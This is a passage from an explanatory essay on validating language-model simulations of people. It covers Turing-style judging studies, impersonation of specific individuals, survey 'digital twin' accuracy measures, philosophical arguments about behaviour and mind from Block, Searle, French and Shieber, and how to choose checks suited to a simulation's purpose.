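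Other comparisons have favoured human judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models judged from spoken dialogues whether a response came from a person or a machine. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for people, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent. Several models labelled most dialogues human, while another was heavily biased towards machine. In the Turing Hotel, Di Maio and colleagues found that agents from every model family were about equally poor judges, even though the prompt explicitly presented the task as a Turing test.

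In October 2026, Agarwal reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots had identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. This count alone doesn't show how poorly they performed, because the detection rate also depends on how many tests included an AI participant. The number of people the chatbots mistook for AI matters too, since a judge that calls almost everyone human will catch very few machines.

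The prompt can considerably change how well a model judges. When Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a conversation and simply asked who was human, it judged poorly. After they added one conversation with the correct labels, it did moderately well, recognising 59 per cent of the humans and 56 per cent of the machines. It is therefore important to publish the exact prompt with the results.

Researchers can check a model judge before relying on it. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) offers one way to do this, using 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party games. The human interrogators' verdicts are known, so researchers can compare a new judge's verdicts with theirs on the same conversations. The comparison is not entirely fair to the model, because it has to rely on questions the interrogators chose.

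Spotting a machine is also a different task from rating believability, which is what model judges do in simulation studies such as GATSim's study of commuters. GPT-5's ability to notice punctuation is no evidence that it can judge whether commuters' behaviour is believable. People from the group that the agents represent should rate a sample of the same behaviour, and the researcher should use the model for the rest only if its ratings agree with theirs.

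### Which differences matter

A classifier can be highly accurate by relying on a trivial difference between real and simulated people. Suppose every simulated voter holds exactly the views of the real voter it represents, but always ends a message with a full stop, which the real voters never do. A classifier would tell them apart every time, yet the simulation would still forecast the election correctly.

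Judges can also miss a difference that matters. Suppose 45 per cent of real voters support a new tax but 55 per cent of simulated ones do, and their answers are otherwise identical. The best classifier would label every supporter simulated and every opponent real, and it would be right 55 per cent of the time. Most panels of judges would be too small to detect such a difference, yet the simulation would predict the wrong result in a referendum.

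Accuracy therefore measures how easily two sources can be told apart, but is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Commercial detectors of AI text have the same limitation. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three of them in 2026, including GPTZero, GPTZero relies on how surprising a text's words are and how much that surprise varies. These measures may show that a language model wrote a nurse's lines, but not whether a nurse would refuse the request in them.

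Whether a difference matters depends on what the simulation is for. Average word length probably does not affect how a rumour spreads through a forum, but a difference in toxicity could affect who replies to whom and how quickly an argument grows. Pagan and colleagues' separate analysis of individual features is useful because the BERT classifier's overall accuracy does not distinguish between these two differences.

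To learn more, a researcher could give both sets of texts the same spelling, punctuation and length, then train a new classifier on them. If its accuracy drops to chance, the old classifier was probably relying on those surface features. Garcia and colleagues' human judges still beat chance after a similar change to the machine's answers, so some other difference must have remained.

The researcher can test whether a remaining difference matters by changing the simulation. If simulated users are less hostile than real ones, for example, a second version could use agents whose messages match the real level of hostility. Similar results in both versions would suggest that the difference has little effect in that study. If a rumour spreads twice as far in the second version, the first was unreliable, even if every judge thought humans had written its messages.

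## Passing as someone and passing as a particular person

A simulated agent sometimes represents one real person, such as a voter whom researchers have interviewed or a manager whose messages an assistant drafts. The relevant measure is then individual fidelity, meaning how closely the agent matches that person. A stranger can say whether the agent sounds human but not whether it sounds like the person it represents. Some researchers have therefore used the person's friends as judges, while others have used no judges and compared the agent's answers with the person's own.

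### The same replies, judged by strangers and by friends

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, worked with one volunteer's private messages, 72,652 over about ten years. The volunteer and five versions of a simulated agent, all running on a small open model from the Qwen family, each answered 60 questions. Half were about everyday matters, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half were about lasting opinions, such as whether facts or opinions matter more in the news.

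Judges saw the six replies in random order and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who had only a short profile covering work, education and demographics.

The friends ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any agent's, but the strangers clearly preferred one agent's replies to the real ones. The friends found that same agent one of the least convincing, so a developer who had tested only with strangers could easily have picked one of the worst versions.

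The statistical tests make this contrast look more general than it is. The strangers' preference has a p-value of about 5 in 100 million. Five judges casting one vote each could never produce a p-value below 1 in 32, so the tests must count every ranking separately. The results are good evidence of how these twelve people judged these questions, but much weaker evidence of how other judges would. A different volunteer might also be easier or harder to imitate.

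### Training for style, looking things up for opinions

One of the five agents ran on a model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on the volunteer's messages. Two left the model unchanged and used retrieval. For each question, the program searched the message archive and put relevant messages into the prompt, much as the Smallville program did with its log. The last two combined fine-tuning with retrieval.

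Friends liked the combined agents best, then the fine-tuned one, then the two that used retrieval alone. In direct comparisons, a combined agent beat its retrieval-only counterpart 69 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned agent 61 per cent. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter, and that retrieval helped most with opinions, where the reply has to fit what the volunteer has said before.

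When asked about films, for instance, the fine-tuned agent gave a short reply in the volunteer's manner, naming mysteries and science fiction. A retrieval agent mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. A combined agent was brief and specific, and cited *Interstellar*. One of these agents said it mostly liked action and fantasy, and another said it mostly liked science fiction, so at least one was wrong about the volunteer's taste. Retrieval gives an agent material for an opinion, but that opinion may still differ from the volunteer's.

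The best agent's replies also became more similar to the volunteer's as the researchers extended the archive from one year to about eight. The similarity then levelled off, perhaps because older messages reflect habits the volunteer has dropped. The researchers measured similarity with BLEU and other word-overlap scores, not with the friends' rankings.

### Friends who text and friends who don't

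In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 human judges each had several three-minute chats, either with someone they knew or with a language model imitating that person. The models imitated 12 people in all. After each chat, the judge said whether the partner was the real person or an AI.

Judges accepted the real person as human in 70.5 per cent of chats. The best imitation, a small Llama model fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a searchable memory of them, passed in 44.4 per cent. Larger models with the same kind of memory and a sample conversation, but no fine-tuning, did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 25 per cent of chats and GPT-4o in 5 per cent. Students who were strangers had taken GPT-4o for human in 77 per cent of games in an earlier two-party test, though with a different prompt.

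The difference is clearer in the sensitivity measure d′, which corrects for how suspicious the judges were. For Claude it works out at 1.21, so people who knew the target could tell this imitation from the real person about as well as strangers could tell ELIZA from a human. For the best imitation it is 0.68, twice the 0.34 that strangers achieved against GPT-4. All these models are now old, and the gap between prompting and fine-tuning may have narrowed.

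How often a judge texted the target predicted accuracy, but how close they were did not. Siblings and good friends who rarely exchanged messages with the target struggled, presumably because they knew the target's voice and opinions but not how he or she types. Judges chosen because they know the target therefore need to know him or her in the medium used for the test.

Judges succeeded when they asked about something recent or local, such as the last Super Bowl halftime show or where their partner was at the time. These questions reveal that a model lacks live information, not that it imitates a person poorly. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties, who may be better than average at spotting a language model.

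### The Personal Imitation Game

Neither study shows how well a human impostor would do. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who are you?* with the Personal Imitation Game, which has three players, as Turing's game did. An interrogator chats with two people called X and Y. One is the target, whom the interrogator knows, and the other is a mutual acquaintance pretending to be the target. The interrogator has ten minutes to decide which is which.

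Friends could identify each other at once by asking what they gave each other for their birthdays. The researchers therefore set a problem to discuss in each round and banned personal questions unrelated to it. The problems were rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, stopping a runaway train, and dealing with a bomb in a museum.

Ten groups of three students first played the game without any machine, each student taking every role once. Interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 39 to 73. The data don't show that people do better than chance at this. Interrogators who were wrong still reported 72 per cent confidence on average. Close friendship may help both the interrogator and the impersonator. Interrogators were wrong in every round only in the closest group, and right in every round only in the next two closest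 groups.

In interviews afterwards, most groups of players said they had relied on word choice, typing habits such as typos and emoji, and how organised, diligent or sociable the person seemed. They rarely mentioned values, preferences or demographic details. The topics probably explain part of this, since people have little reason to reveal their politics when discussing an elephant on a roof.

The researchers then built an agent to imitate the paper's lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. The prompt contained his personality scores, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and the 50 most relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received. Twenty of his friends played in pairs, unaware that one of the players would be a machine.

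| Who the interrogator met | Interrogator chose | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and human impostor (students) | The target | 17 of 30 | 39–73% |
| Agent and a friend, both posing as the author | The agent | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| The author and the agent | The author | 13 of 20 | 43–82% |

None of these results differs significantly from chance. The agent may be a better impostor than the author's friends, but 7 out of 10 isn't enough evidence to show it. The last row doesn't show that the agent passed, either. If friends really recognise the author 65 per cent of the time, a study would need about 85 independent rounds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. On Turing's own comparison, the agent fooled interrogators in 7 of 20 rounds (35 per cent) and the human impostors in 13 of 30 (43 per cent), which is also not a significant difference.

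The contest with the friends was uneven. The agent had ten years of messages to draw on, while the friend had to improvise from memory, like the crowdworkers who played characters from Smallville. The author was also at a disadvantage in the rounds against his own imitation, because he held two conversations at once. All 20 friends were men aged 24 to 41, and many worked or studied in computing.

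Their comments are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the agent overdid the author's style. It used too many emoji, began three messages with the same greeting, and used a phrase early in the conversation that he normally saves for the end. It also let an insult pass when, according to one friend, he would have pushed back. When the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had travelled together, the agent did not pick up on the reference. A stranger would have had no reason to find any of this odd. Only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, so an agent can pass as human while seeming a poor imitation of a particular person.

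### What "85 per cent" means

Researchers who simulate survey respondents usually care more about matching people's answers than their use of emoji. The best-known such study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories, work, health and politics. To simulate each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person. They then compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as religion, family and trust in institutions.

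The first version of the study reported an accuracy of 85 per cent, but this does not mean that 85 per cent of the answers matched. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later and used that consistency as the yardstick:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of answers the agent matches}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}$$

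Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. An agent that matches 68 of her original answers has a normalised accuracy of 68/80, or 85 per cent.

The current version adds the raw figures, uses Claude Opus 5.5, and leaves out 27 questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. With the older model, GPT-4o, the interview agents' normalised accuracy on the remaining questions is 83 per cent.

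| Basis for the answers | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | about 75% |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 77% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A program with no information about the individuals scores about 75 per cent on the normalised scale by always giving the most popular answer. The interview raises raw accuracy by 9 points over basic demographics, a real gain, though it sounds smaller than 85 per cent.

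An agent can also score above 100 per cent. Suppose an undecided person says yes 80 per cent of the time. They will give the same answer twice in 68 per cent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always predicts yes for this person is right 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 118 per cent (80/68). People's inconsistency therefore makes it easier than it sounds for an agent to be "as accurate as the person".

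### Why a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with this

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported a much less favourable result. A digital twin here is an agent built from one person's data, in this case their answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers ran 19 new studies with the people and their twins, and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged 0.20.

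Yet Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study of twins from the same data set that reported a normalised accuracy of 88 per cent. Both figures can be right, because twins can score well on accuracy by giving answers that most people share, while correlation depends on predicting how people differ from one another.

Suppose 80 of 100 people say yes to a question and 20 say no. Their twins also give 80 yeses and 20 noes, but only 7 of those noes match a person who said no. The twins are then wrong about 13 people who said no and 13 who said yes, so 74 of the 100 are right. If people repeat their own answer 87 per cent of the time, normalised accuracy is 85 per cent. In 67 cases both the person and the twin said yes, so the correlation is

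$$r=\frac{7\times 67-13\times 13}{20\times 80}\approx 0.19$$

A program that predicted yes for everyone would be right 80 times, more often than the twins, but it would not identify anyone who said no.

The new studies show the same pattern. On a measure of how close the answers were, where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, agents given only the person's demographics 0.746, agents with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The 500 answers helped more with telling people apart, raising the correlation from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20.

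Some correlations in the two studies also measure different things. Park and colleagues often correlate one person's answers across several questions, whereas Peng and colleagues correlate many people's answers to one question. In five games played for real money, the interview agents' choices correlated with the person's at 0.48 on average when calculated across games. This figure is high partly because people tend to give more in some games than in others. Within a single game, where the agent has to predict which people are more generous, the average was 0.11. People's own choices two weeks apart correlated at only 0.44 on this measure.

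But the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap. On survey questions with ordered answers, the interview agents reached about 0.57 across people, far above 0.20. The most likely reason is how much information the agents already had about the subject. According to a model's check of transcripts for 200 of the participants, the interview stated or implied the answer to 41 per cent of the survey questions, but gave a basis for inferring the choice in only 5.5 per cent of the games. Many of Peng and colleagues' outcomes were also far removed from what the twins had been told. A better model alone may not help much, since none of the set-ups the team tried, including some with newer models, exceeded 0.23.

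How closely an agent matches a particular person thus depends on the question as well as the agent. On the General Social Survey, agents given both a person's interview and their survey answers agreed with that person 73 per cent of the time, and with an agent given no information about them 64 per cent of the time. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, however, the digital twins' answers were closer to those of an agent with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

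### The right voice and the right answers

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that these survey-based agents have not been tested with judges who know the person. A high score on one test gives little reason to expect a high score on the other. Friends rely on a person's way of speaking, which is almost irrelevant to predicting that person's answers. When Park and colleagues reduced the interviews to bullet points, which removed the way of speaking but kept the facts, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent.

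In the Personal Imitation Game, people who knew the target paid attention to words and typing habits and seldom to values. An agent could satisfy them by using the target's slang and emoji, even if its political views came from the language model rather than the target, because nobody had asked about politics.

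## Whether behaviour alone can show human likeness

An agent with both the right voice and the right answers would still match a person only in what it says and does, and people who call a program human-like often mean more than that. For example, an actor might play a patient with back pain so that medical students can practise. She behaves outwardly like a patient, wincing when a student presses her spine. If she has prepared well, she also responds as a patient would to new situations, such as a student suddenly suggesting surgery. But her inner process and her experience differ from a patient's, because she winces on purpose and feels no pain.

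The same four questions apply to a patient played by a language model, and a judge can observe only the outward behaviour. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about how much behaviour reveals of the rest. They mostly wanted to know whether a machine could think or understand. Most simulations don't need to do either, but the arguments also help show which conclusions a judge's verdict can support.

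### A machine that looks up every reply

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with his game because he thought that defining "machine" and "think" by common usage would lead to something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) interprets the game as a thought experiment rather than a design for a contest. According to Gonçalves, Turing would have been content to use chess, but chose conversation because his critics dismissed chess as rule-bound and regarded language as the mark of thought.

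Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that no behaviour, however good, is enough for intelligence. He first strengthens the view he wants to refute. Because human judges are easy to fool and may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style, he drops the judge and supposes that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he maintains, no intelligence.

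Block describes a machine whose programmers write down every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the interrogator's second remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

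The table would be enormous. Suppose the interrogator types only 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 1,000. The number of possible inputs is

$$1000^{100}=(10^3)^{100}=10^{300}$$

and the machine needs a reply for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would remain. Block himself estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour's test. He replies that the size doesn't matter. If intelligence simply *is* a capacity for sensible replies, then an unintelligent machine with that capacity should be a contradiction, and it isn't one, even if nobody could ever build it.

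### Why nobody could build it

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants Block's logical point but asks what we should conclude about a real machine that has passed. He first argues that good replies to randomly chosen questions are evidence of a general capacity, just as we can estimate how much of a board is red by throwing darts at it at random. If a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles more than 75 out of 100 random ones is below e^(−100/16), or about 1 in 500.

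A memorising machine would need a table covering at least half of all possible conversations, which is hardly easier to store than all of them. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words and carries about 5 bits per word, so 100 words have about 10¹⁵⁰ likely forms, compared with 10³⁰⁰ for random words. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber generously assumes that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 2⁶⁶⁴. At 5 bits per word, the table would run out of space after about 133 words, less than a minute of speech. He also allows for the time signals take to cross the store, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A spherical store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, would run out after 5.6 seconds of speech.

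The argument also applies to typed tests, although typing is slower than speech. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, a judge typically sent about four messages. If those messages totalled 40 words, a table would need around 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 10¹² bits. A table of replies that size would cover about eight words of conversation, so a model that chats sensibly for five minutes can't be looking up a complete reply to everything a judge might type, although it may reproduce particular passages from its training text.

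Behaviour, together with some physics, can therefore rule out one inner process, but many others remain possible. Shieber says he has only answered Block's argument, not shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. Block also suggests, more tentatively, a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. Its size need not grow with the length of the conversation, so Shieber's limit on storage doesn't exclude it.

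The sampling argument also requires questions from the whole range of possible conversation, which real tests seldom include. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, and a hundred passes in small talk are little evidence of how a machine would handle a conversation about bereavement or a tax return. Shieber adds that only the interrogator gets the proof. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell whether the interrogator kept to subjects that the program handles well, which is a good reason to distrust the sample dialogues in papers and product announcements.

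### The Chinese room

Searle denies that giving right answers, however many, amounts to understanding. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. If the rules were good enough, a Chinese speaker outside would take his answers for a native speaker's. Searle argues that he still would not understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does. He concludes that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. He holds that brains have intentionality because of their causal powers, and that a machine would need equal powers to have it.

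The best-known answer is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of the room and that the whole system of man, rules and paper may understand Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), calls the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll might, if certain other conditions for understanding are met. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle objects that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. His opponent answers that nobody claimed they did, because the reply credits the system, not the man, with understanding.

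The systems reply seems right that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the room fails to understand it, just as a person can understand English though no single brain cell does. But the reply doesn't show that the room understands Chinese either. Asking more questions wouldn't resolve the dispute, because both sides already agree about the room's answers. They disagree about which inner processes count as understanding, and no Turing-style test can decide that. A company that wanted the room to predict what Chinese shoppers will say could ignore the dispute, as long as the answers stayed accurate when the questions changed.

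### Questions about a life the machine has not lived

French is more optimistic about what questions can reveal. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepts that a machine able to pass would have to be intelligent, but he doubts that anyone will build one without giving it a human life. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he says that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do, and that the right questions could even detect physical differences between the candidates.

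These "subcognitive" questions probe associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001) gives examples to be rated from 1 to 10, such as how good "Flugly" is as the name of a glamorous Hollywood actress or of an accountant in a W. C. Fields film, and how good banana peels are as musical instruments. The interrogator first averages ratings from many people, then identifies the candidate whose ratings are furthest from those averages as the computer.

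Results from current models challenge French's claim that a program must have lived a human life to pass as human. GPT-4.5 has not, yet with its persona it usually beat real people in Jones and Bergen's games, where asking about human experiences was one of the judges' weakest strategies. Learning from the writing of billions of people may be enough. French could fairly answer that those tests weren't rigorous, because no judge arrived with a table of average ratings. The rock climbers who questioned ChatGPT-4 also found it unconvincing about fear, which is the sort of gap he predicted. The games therefore refute his claim for casual tests but leave it open for rigorous ones.

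His scoring rule can mistake a person for the computer. Suppose people's ratings of each item follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A typical person's ratings then differ from the average by about 1.6 points per item, while a program that always gives the average has no error and would pass as the person. This could realistically happen, since the agents in the Spanish cooperation game clustered so closely. A better rule would check whether a candidate's answers are as far from the average as a person's usually are.

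An intelligent alien would also fail the "Flugly" question, so failing it is better evidence about whether something is human than about whether it is intelligent. This makes the question less suitable for testing thinking but useful for testing simulated people. For example, a firm that wants simulated customers to choose between product names depends on the kind of associations the question tests.

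Gonçalves holds that language models now pass Turing's test, and that their success shows a program can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He also insists that Turing excluded machines engineered specifically to pass. Turing wanted human-like mistakes to arise from learning, and in a 1951 broadcast he called arranging a machine's education to produce a planned result a "gross form of cheating". GPT-4.5's success is doubtful by that standard because, although OpenAI trained the model for general use, it did well only with a persona that the researchers had picked for its effect on judges.

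### Likeness in the eyes of a particular judge

In a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, Turing observed that whether we find something intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, turn a similar idea into a definition. A judge meets either a genuine B or an agent A that has instructions to imitate B, with equal chances of each. A passes if

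$$P(\text{judge is right})\le \tfrac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$$

where ε is a small margin. With ε = 0.1, the judge may be right up to 60 per cent of the time. In the basic version the judge is another B, just as people judge people in Turing's game. In the universal version anyone or anything can judge.

A stricter test would require that no possible judge could tell A from B. A's replies would then have to match B's, with the same frequencies, in every conceivable context. Mitropolsky and colleagues point out that there is no good way to test this, because the contexts are endless. The claim "indistinguishable from a person" is therefore incomplete unless the writer states who was judging.

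They illustrate how much the judge's knowledge matters using the example of agents, called Bs, that all share a password. An imitator fails as soon as the judge asks for the password, however well it does otherwise, but it can pass if it can question a real B beforehand. Hospital ward slang works in much the same way, which is one reason to let nurses judge simulated nurses.

The definition also helps when researchers use a stand-in for real people. Suppose doctors are right at most 55 per cent of the time when telling actors from real patients, and at most 55 per cent when telling a simulated patient from the actors. If the same doctors ask the same questions and apply the same standards, the two 5-point margins above chance add up, so the doctors would be right at most 60 per cent of the time when telling the simulated patient from real ones. This no longer follows if the doctors or questions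 differ. The definition also sets no lower limit on accuracy, so an imitator passes even if judges regularly pick it as the real person over an actual one.

Mitropolsky and colleagues tried the test on nine language models that imitated and judged one another. The ranking broadly agreed with standard benchmarks. This suggests imitation draws on general ability, but it doesn't show how well any of the models would imitate people.

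### Three shoppers with the same receipts

Even a perfect judge has to work from a record of behaviour, and different inner processes can leave the same record. Suppose that for a year brand A coffee costs £4 and brand B costs £4.50. Anna buys A every week because she bought it the week before. Ben checks the prices each week and buys whichever is cheaper. Each ends the year with the same 52 receipts for brand A, so no statistic or observer could tell the two piles apart.

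Then the price of A rises to £5. Anna still buys it, and Ben switches to B. A third shopper, Cara, also bought A all year, but she would stop buying it if it cost over £1 more than B.

| Price of A (B costs £4.50) | Anna, habit | Ben, lowest price | Cara, loyal up to £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4.00 | A | A | A |
| £5.00 | A | B | A |
| £6.00 | A | B | B |

For a shop with 1,000 such customers, weekly sales of A were £4,000 last year whatever the mix of Annas, Bens and Caras. At £5, the shop takes £5,000 if all the customers are Annas, nothing if they are all Bens, and £2,500 if half are Annas and half are Bens. The shop wanted to know how the price rise would affect sales, and a simulation could match every receipt from last year and still get that wrong by thousands of pounds.

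Raising the price to £5 distinguishes Ben from the other two but doesn't distinguish Anna from Cara, who leaves A only when its price exceeds £5.50. Each change in conditions rules out some explanations, and a forecast becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the conditions researchers have tested.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a real example of this in programs that make simulated robots walk. A very simple program, which repeated a fixed rhythm and ignored the robot's sensors, did about as well on the usual benchmarks as programs trained to use the sensors. When the sensor readings became unreliable, the trained programs got much worse, while the simple one kept working. Cherep and colleagues conclude that researchers should study agents as behavioural scientists study animals and people, by deliberately changing their surroundings and observing how they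 respond. With simulated shoppers, that would mean raising a price or removing a brand, then comparing their response with that of real shoppers who faced the same change.

### Producing a pattern and explaining it

Many researchers want a simulation to explain behaviour as well as reproduce it. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, argue that these are separate achievements. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, as people can, though not in the way most people do. Similarly, a barometer helps predict the weather without producing it.

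They sort simulations into four levels by what the modeller has specified and supported with evidence. At level 0, the simulation works, but the modeller hasn't stated a pattern for it to reproduce. At level 1, the modeller has defined the pattern and the simulation produces it. At level 2, the modeller also proposes how the pattern arises and says which parts of the program stand for which real causes. At level 3, the modeller also gives evidence for that proposal.

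In their example, simulated users of a social media platform split into hostile camps, and human judges find the quarrels believable. This is level 1. The split might come from the prompts, from who is connected to whom, or from the algorithm that picks what users see, and the judges' approval doesn't show which. The modeller reaches level 2 by proposing that users respond to posts they agree with and that the algorithm then spreads those posts. To reach level 3, the modeller could take the users' opinions from a real survey, weaken the algorithm's effect and check whether the split shrinks as it does in studies of real platforms.

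Language models make level 2 harder to reach. In an older simulation, the modeller writes the rule, such as buying when the price falls below a threshold, so anyone can inspect and dispute it. With a language model, the modeller writes "you are a careful shopper" and assumes that the training data contain the right patterns for careful shoppers. Zhao, Pham and Vincent want modellers to state this assumption and test it separately for each subject. The prompt can also specify the behaviour being tested. An agent told to switch when brand A becomes more expensive will probably switch, but this shows only that it followed the instruction. Even listing both prices in the prompt could turn an Anna into a Ben, because real shoppers don't always look at both.

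They also warn against using evidence about single agents to support claims about a society. Showing that an agent can remember facts helps find bugs, but doesn't explain why the simulated users became hostile. Smallville's interviews have this limitation because a believable account of Klaus's day isn't evidence that news spreads through the town as it would among people.

The scale is better at showing what kind of claim a modeller is making than how strong it is. Zhao, Pham and Vincent acknowledge that adding some evidence is easy, and leave each field to decide how much is enough. They also say that models which only reproduce a pattern cannot be used to test untried conditions. That seems slightly too strict. If a simulation correctly predicted the effects of a price rise, a shortage and a new competitor, a shop would have some reason to trust it about the next price rise, even if nobody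 knew how it worked. The shop would have much less reason to trust it about something unlike these, such as rationing. In that case, a tested account of the mechanism would be far more useful than another good match with the past.

### How strongly behaviour supports each claim

Behaviour can strongly support the claim that an agent outwardly acts like a person. If a test has enough suitable judges, a human baseline and a margin set in advance, little doubt remains, but the result holds only for the judges and situations tested.

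Evidence that agents would behave like people in new situations is indirect, and its strength varies a great deal. It is good when researchers have changed conditions in several ways and the agents reacted as people did each time. An ordinary believability rating adds very little evidence, because Anna and Ben would get the same rating.

It is easier to rule out explanations of how an agent works from its behaviour than to identify the right one. Five minutes of sensible conversation rule out a look-up table, and Klaus's three lunches show that nothing in the prompt told the model he had already eaten. Detailed similarities can add evidence, for example if agents hesitate over the same choices as people and make the same unusual mistakes. But researchers can learn more about how an agent produces its behaviour by examining the program. They can read its log, or remove a component or change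 one line of the prompt and run the same day again, which they can't do with a person.

Behaviour is weakest as evidence of experience. Block recalls an older argument that perfect actors could show every sign of pain without feeling any, while people with enough training in self-control could feel pain and never show it. In everyday life we still trust a wince, partly because other people have bodies and brains like our own. We have less reason to trust a language model's reports of pain. Its training text contains countless descriptions of pain, so it would produce a convincing complaint about a sore back whether or not it felt anything. Such a complaint is therefore almost no evidence that a simulated patient suffers, and the lack of one would be no evidence that the patient doesn't.

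## Matching the checks to the use of the simulation

A simulated patient that feels no pain can still help train doctors, because the training does not depend on the pain. Under Sargent's concept of operational validity, any difference between simulated and real people likewise matters only if it makes the simulation too inaccurate for its purpose. Researchers therefore have to settle the purpose before they choose the checks.

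### Game characters and practice partners

The goal in a game is for players to believe in the character, so they are the right judges, and a fault that none of them notices does no harm. They should meet the character in normal play, for as long as they would in the finished game, because a shopkeeper who is charming for ten minutes may repeat himself over twenty hours. A developer who already has a scripted shopkeeper can give that version to half the players and a version run by a language model to the other half. If players find the scripted one just as convincing, the language model isn't worth its cost.

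Taillandier and colleagues argue that agents built on language models have most to offer in games and training exercises, where engaging interaction matters more than a close match with data. But training needs stricter checks than entertainment, because a convincing partner can teach the wrong lesson. For example, new managers might practise calming an angry simulated colleague. Language models tend to be too agreeable, which Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, count among the main obstacles to accurate simulation. So the simulated colleague may calm down after any apology, however clumsy. An expert who read only a skilful trainee's conversation would not notice this fault.

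Experts should write both good and bad replies to the same outburst from the agent, and check that it reacts to each as a real colleague would. Trainees must also be able to use the skill with real people. Better scores with the agent would be weak evidence of this, because trainees may only have learned how to handle the agent. An organisation could instead randomly assign 128 trainees either to practise with the agent or to spend the same time on the usual course. Each trainee would then have a difficult conversation with a real person, scored by an assessor who doesn't know which group the trainee was in. This sample would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups' average scores.

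### A plan for testing a ranking rule

A ranking rule decides the order in which a social network shows posts to a user. Researchers would like to test new rules on simulated users first, because experiments on real ones are slow and expensive. As Larooij and Törnberg argue, such a simulation has to accurately reproduce when and how real users react, even if the simulated users' posts don't sound human.

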